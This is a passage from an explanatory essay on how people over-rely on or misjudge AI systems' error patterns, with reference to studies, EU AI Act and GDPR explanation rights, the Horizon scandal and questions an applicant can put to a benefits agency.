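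The results for mistakes on easy tasks may differ because participants saw different amounts of the AI's work. Participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues saw one answer at a time, while those in the Microsoft experiment saw ten attempts and a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if it is clear enough, as they do with calculators, which are very good at arithmetic but can't do anything else. If so, a single absurd mistake that spreads online may lower people's expectations more than the same mistake would if they saw it alongside the system's other results.

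### Updates that break a learned picture

Even someone who has learned exactly where a system fails can misjudge it after it changes. Suppose the invented agency bought System A, and its clerks catch all 100 errors in every 1,000 letters by rereading the handwritten ones. After an update, the system makes only 20 errors per 1,000 letters, all in typed letters with two columns. If the clerks still reread only handwritten letters, all 20 errors affect decisions, whereas none did before.

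Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, reproduced this problem in a game. Players recruited online decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost 16. Players could also choose to get the right answer without the system, which earned nothing. Accepting all the advice therefore earned

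0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round on average

Players could make money only by learning which objects the system got wrong, such as blue squares. A player who knew this pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the system's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, it now failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, it began to fail on objects it had got right before. Their scores fell below those of players whose system had not improved, and settled only after they had learned the new pattern. The update raised a player's maximum earnings by only 0.2 cents a round, while each new error a player missed cost 16 cents.

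Retraining a system often introduces new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. The second version ranked cases better every time, but got some cases wrong that the first had got right. Compatibility scores, where 1 means no new errors, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

Developers can reduce new errors by changing what they train the system to minimise:

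total penalty = usual penalty for errors + λ × extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A higher λ reduces new errors but eventually lowers accuracy. In these tests, developers could avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy. An agency that buys its system can't set λ, but it can ask the supplier which cases got worse, or run its own test letters through both versions and tell the clerks what changed.

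### Training people and teaching them rules

General training in how to use AI may not help people see its limits. In the consultants' experiment, the prompting materials slightly improved work on the shoe task, but only 60% of the consultants who received them chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone. If the materials had no effect, a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to doubt that learning to prompt well protects people from over-reliance.

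More specific lessons would teach people where a system fails. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of cases that an AI system often got wrong, describe each group in a short rule, and teach people the rules. After these lessons, people with AI help classified certain images more accurately but did no better on exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

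They use two numbers to judge whether a rule is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the system's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct outputs in the group

Suppose the agency's system makes 100 errors in 1,000 letters, and 40 of those errors are in the 100 letters about psychiatric illness. A rule to check those 100 letters has a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. A reviewer who followed the rule would find 40 errors, while one who checked 100 letters at random would find about 10.

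Stringham and colleagues counted a group of cases as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the cases wrong. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. A person who perfectly learned the rule for recognizing that group would still have no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but short rules will probably cover a smaller share of errors as systems improve, because fewer groups will have such high error rates. Where errors have serious consequences, a lower cut-off could be used, and more rules would then count as worth teaching.

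Someone also has to find the rules. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods for doing this on groups they already knew about. One method came close to finding the groups, but the one from the 2023 study did not. Poor rules may therefore explain part of that study's disappointing result.

How researchers measured success may explain more of it. When Stringham and colleagues taught people about a model's known failures, people got better at predicting where it would go wrong, but they were no more accurate when using its help. Knowing that an output is doubtful helps only if someone can produce a better one. If the agency's caseworkers would also get 40 of the 100 psychiatric letters wrong, they would gain nothing by setting aside the system's output. The rule would still be useful if it led the agency to send those letters to a specialist.

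### Showing accuracy for each task

A simpler remedy is to display the system's accuracy for the task in a label such as "handwritten letters: 88% read correctly". Biswas and colleagues recommend something similar but did not test it. The main argument for labels is that they can be based on far more cases than one person sees. A caseworker who checks ten handwritten letters has a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) of finding no errors, and might conclude that the system has no trouble with handwriting. A label would also help new caseworkers from their first day, and the agency could change it after a system update.

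People may not give a label as much weight as it deserves. In the Microsoft experiment, every participant saw a summary of the tool's results before bidding, yet the bids varied much less than the error rates did. The experiment can't show whether the bids would have varied even less without the summary, since nobody bid without it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments (2025)*, people in a low-accuracy condition believed more strongly than those in a high-accuracy condition that the average person does better than the AI, but by a modest 0.31 standard deviations.

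Other attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured over-reliance and under-reliance, not just how often people agreed with the AI. The interventions had a positive effect in 7 studies, a negative effect in 5 and no clear effect in 6. Participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the results may not apply to caseworkers who make the same kind of decision every day.

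The agency would therefore need to test its labels on its own staff. It could show the labels to a random half of its caseworkers and have both halves review old files with confirmed answers. It could then compare how many errors each half catches and how many correct outputs each half changes.

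## What a person affected by a decision can find out and contest

An agency can count its own wrongful refusals and test how well its caseworkers catch them, but an applicant has to get those figures from someone else or manage without them. European Union (EU) law gives people a right to reasons for some automated decisions, but under that law the record of a system's accuracy goes mainly to the organisation using it. Courts have sometimes accepted a computer's output without seeing any record of its accuracy.

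### Who receives the accuracy figures

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, biometrics and access to essential services, including public benefits.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give its users instructions that include the accuracy the system reached in testing, how the supplier measured it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also, "when appropriate", cover performance for particular groups of people. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify a figure.

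If the invented agency were in the EU, its supplier would have to mention that handwriting lowers the system's accuracy. It is less clear whether the supplier would have to give separate accuracy figures for typed and handwritten letters. The agency would need those figures to work out how accurate the system is on the letters it receives.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a system, such as caseworkers, to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance and override its output. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border control from this check, so it might not have helped someone in Robert Dillon's position. A lookalike can also fool both people.

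None of these duties requires anyone to tell the applicant how accurate the system is, but the applicant may be able to find out through a public database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* includes the instructions for use among the items suppliers must register, and Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 71) — EU database for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule that most registered information is open to the public. Anyone could then look up the accuracy figures in the instructions.

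The database has two large gaps. Suppliers do not submit instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration or border control. A supplier can also declare that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The supplier must still register the system, but without instructions. A supplier might make this declaration for software that only reads letters, even though a misread letter can cause a wrongful refusal. Amendments in 2026 removed the duty to summarise the grounds for such a declaration.

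### Why the figures may not arrive until 2030

The duties in Articles 13 to 15 were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act will not apply to a system already in use when the duties start unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the invented agency's system is already running and its design stays the same, the Act may not require the supplier to give the agency accuracy figures until then. The agency can still demand them in its contract, and it has more bargaining power before it buys.

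### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to reasons for automated decisions. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer, called CK in court papers, not creditworthy. But the information the firm then gave CK suggested that CK's credit was very good.

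The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by handing over a formula or describing every step. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had shown CK, the person it assessed.

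An explanation of what would have changed the result can expose a reading error. Suppose the agency tells the applicant that the diagnosis date of 8 March did not meet the criterion, but 3 March would have. If the doctor's letter gives 3 March, the applicant knows that the system misread it.

The ruling did not require the firm to disclose how often its assessments were right. An expert in the Austrian case had proposed also giving CK a list of scores the firm produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The list would have helped CK check that the firm used the rule it described, but it would not have shown whether people with low scores failed to pay their bills.

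A separate GDPR right lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct, whether or not a machine made the decision. The applicant can therefore ask which date the agency recorded from the letter.

### When a caseworker signs the decision

The right that CK used applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A caseworker signed the refusal in the invented example, but the right may still apply. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the court treated a score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. The applicant could argue that a caseworker who signs almost every draft is drawing strongly on the system. But the SCHUFA ruling concerned a score passed between companies, so the argument might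 fail.

The agency's own figures could help show how much a caseworker's signature adds. The system produces 340 refusals, of which 70 are wrong. If caseworkers change only 7 of the 340, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, which suggests that the signature adds little.

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In March 2026 a draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement had delayed a vote on the wider package.

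Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in a listed field. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that this right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. But when a human signs the decision, the AI Act's right may be the only one of the two that clearly applies.

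It is uncertain whether people can use this right yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the starting date as 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments changed the general starting date only for specified provisions, and Article 86 is not one of them. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed provisions. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that an older system is exempt for even longer. The applicant could reply that lawmakers chose not to postpone this right when they rewrote the dates in July 2026. Since a request takes little effort, the applicant can cite both laws.

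The rules fit together as follows:

| Rule | What it provides | Who receives it | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | The record: accuracy and known limits | The agency | December 2027, or as late as August 2030 for existing public systems |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The means to understand limits and override output | Caseworkers | Same |
| AI Act, Annex VIII | The record, through published instructions | The public, with exceptions | Depends on when suppliers must write the instructions |
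| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for one decision | The person affected | August 2026, but open to dispute |
| GDPR, right to an explanation | Reasons for one fully automated decision | The person affected | In force |
| GDPR, right of access | The personal data held about someone | The person affected | In force |

BEUC, a European consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Reasons often will, because the applicant can compare them with the letter. They are less useful when the applicant can't check them, as with a judgement that a condition is not severe enough. The system's record on similar judgements would then be more helpful, but neither right to an explanation clearly includes it.

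An applicant who suspects a pattern of errors could also ask a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, to look into it. The amended Act lets these bodies obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Suppliers object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law used to accept this as a general reason to refuse people access to their data, but the Court of Justice rejected such a blanket rule. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

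The conflict between trade secrecy and disclosure is smaller than it looks, because the formula a firm most wants to protect is of little use to most applicants, and an error rate reveals almost nothing about how a system works. An error rate could still meet the EU's definition of a trade secret, which covers information that has commercial value because it is secret, since a firm benefits from hiding a poor rate from customers. But that is a weak reason to hide it from people harmed by the errors. Accuracy figures in a supplier's instructions also stop being secret once those instructions are in a public database.

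The other objection is that people will game a system they understand. Whether they can depends on which errors the agency discloses. Applicants who learn that the system often misreads handwriting will ask their doctors to type, which will improve the decisions. But if applicants learn that a certain phrase leads the system to award the allowance to people who don't qualify, some will ask their doctors to use it. An agency could therefore publish its rate of wrongful refusals for each kind of letter, and show the details of wrongful awards only to auditors and courts. The objection is stronger for fraud detection, because knowing which cases escape notice would help people commit fraud.

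### What developers and public bodies publish

Anyone can read the system cards that AI developers publish, which report how a new model did in tests of general abilities and safety, without making a legal request. If the agency's supplier built its product on such a model, the card might include results from a test of reading documents. It would not cover the supplier's own instructions to the model or the agency's faxes, so it could support only the kind of rough estimate people make for an untested task.

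Public registers are closer to the decision but often less precise. The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools, includes a field for performance. A public body can fill in that field with an overall accuracy figure, which doesn't show how many eligible people the tool turns away.

More is publicly known about the accuracy of face recognition than about that of most kinds of AI, because NIST publishes error rates for named algorithms. But no error rate exists for photographs of a screen, the rate that mattered most to Dillon. Published figures generally describe a product under test, while a person contesting a decision needs figures for the product in use, including the staff who check it.

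### The presumption that a computer was working

In English courts, the person challenging a computer's output may have to show that something was wrong with it. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

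The Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran it, and courts convicted hundreds of people. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

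Defendants needed evidence to rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly, but they had little chance of getting it. A branch manager could see only that the figures didn't add up. Fujitsu held the records of known errors, and the Post Office failed to disclose what it should have.

Even an excellent general record would have been weak evidence in these cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that software creates a false shortfall in 1 of every 1,000 monthly accounts and theft causes a real shortfall in another 1 of every 1,000. The software is right about 99.9% of accounts, but half the shortfalls it reports are false. Prosecutors see only the reported shortfalls, just as an appeals office sees only refusals.

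In January 2025, the presumption that computers work correctly was still in force, and the Ministry of Justice asked for views on how to reform it. Returning to the old rule would mean proving the reliability of every phone and till whose records are used in court. A narrower rule could require proof only when the other side gives a reason for doubt, but the threshold would need to be low, because the Horizon defendants had reason to doubt the system and no way to document it.

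In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would put the burden on the party that relies on the machine. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the usual standard for expert testimony whenever the same evidence from an expert would have to. That standard requires, among other things, reliable methods and a reliable application of them to the facts of the case. A good general record would help show that the methods are reliable, but a face search on a dark, angled photograph could still fail the second requirement.

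The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. One objection is that it could encourage parties to offer AI output with no expert for the other side to question. Comments closed in February 2026, and under the judiciary's timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It would apply only to federal trials, not to an agency's own decisions.

### Questions for the agency

The invented applicant can use most of this in one letter. The agency may not answer every question, and silence is only weak evidence of a bad record. Suppose 80% of agencies with a poor record would ignore a question about it, and 50% of those with a good record would too. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which would raise a 50% suspicion that the record is poor to about 62%. An agency that stays silent has given no evidence that its system is dependable, though its silence doesn't show that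 this particular refusal is wrong.

1. Which parts of my claim did the AI system handle? If it read the letter and judged the criterion, the applicant should ask about both tasks. A reply that the system "only assisted" a caseworker is not enough, because drafting the refusal is also assistance. If the agency doesn't reply, it is safest to assume that the system did both.

2. What did the system record from my doctor's letter? A wrong date or a missing symptom shows an error in this very decision. If everything matches, the criterion is the next thing to check. If an EU agency doesn't answer, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, as CK did.

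3. How often does the version you used read handwritten letters correctly, and how many did you test? "44 of 50" is a useful answer. "97.5%" is probably the rate for all letters. If the agency has never measured it, or won't say, the applicant has a good argument for asking a person to reread the letter.

4. When you recheck refusals at random, how many are wrong? One in five is a strong reason for a review. The agency may reply with the number of successful appeals instead, but if only 10 of the 70 people it wrongly refused appeal and win, that suggests an error rate of 3%, not 21%. No answer may mean that the agency does no random checks, in which case it can't know how many errors it misses.

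5. Did the system mark my refusal as low-confidence? If so, the chance of an error is about 44%. If not, it is about 11%, which can still justify a review. Without an answer, the applicant should stay with 21%.

6. Did the caseworker read my doctor's letter, and how often do caseworkers change a draft? A caseworker who read only the system's summary could not have noticed a misreading. If caseworkers rarely change drafts, either the drafts are very good or the checks are poor, and the answer to question 4 helps show which. Silence leaves the applicant with no reason to count the signature as a check.

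7. What would have had to be different for me to qualify? If the agency names a fact, such as difficulty climbing stairs, the applicant can ask the doctor for a fuller letter. "Your condition does not meet the criterion" only repeats the decision. If the agency gives that answer or none, the applicant should ask for a fresh decision by someone who has read the letter and can give reasons.
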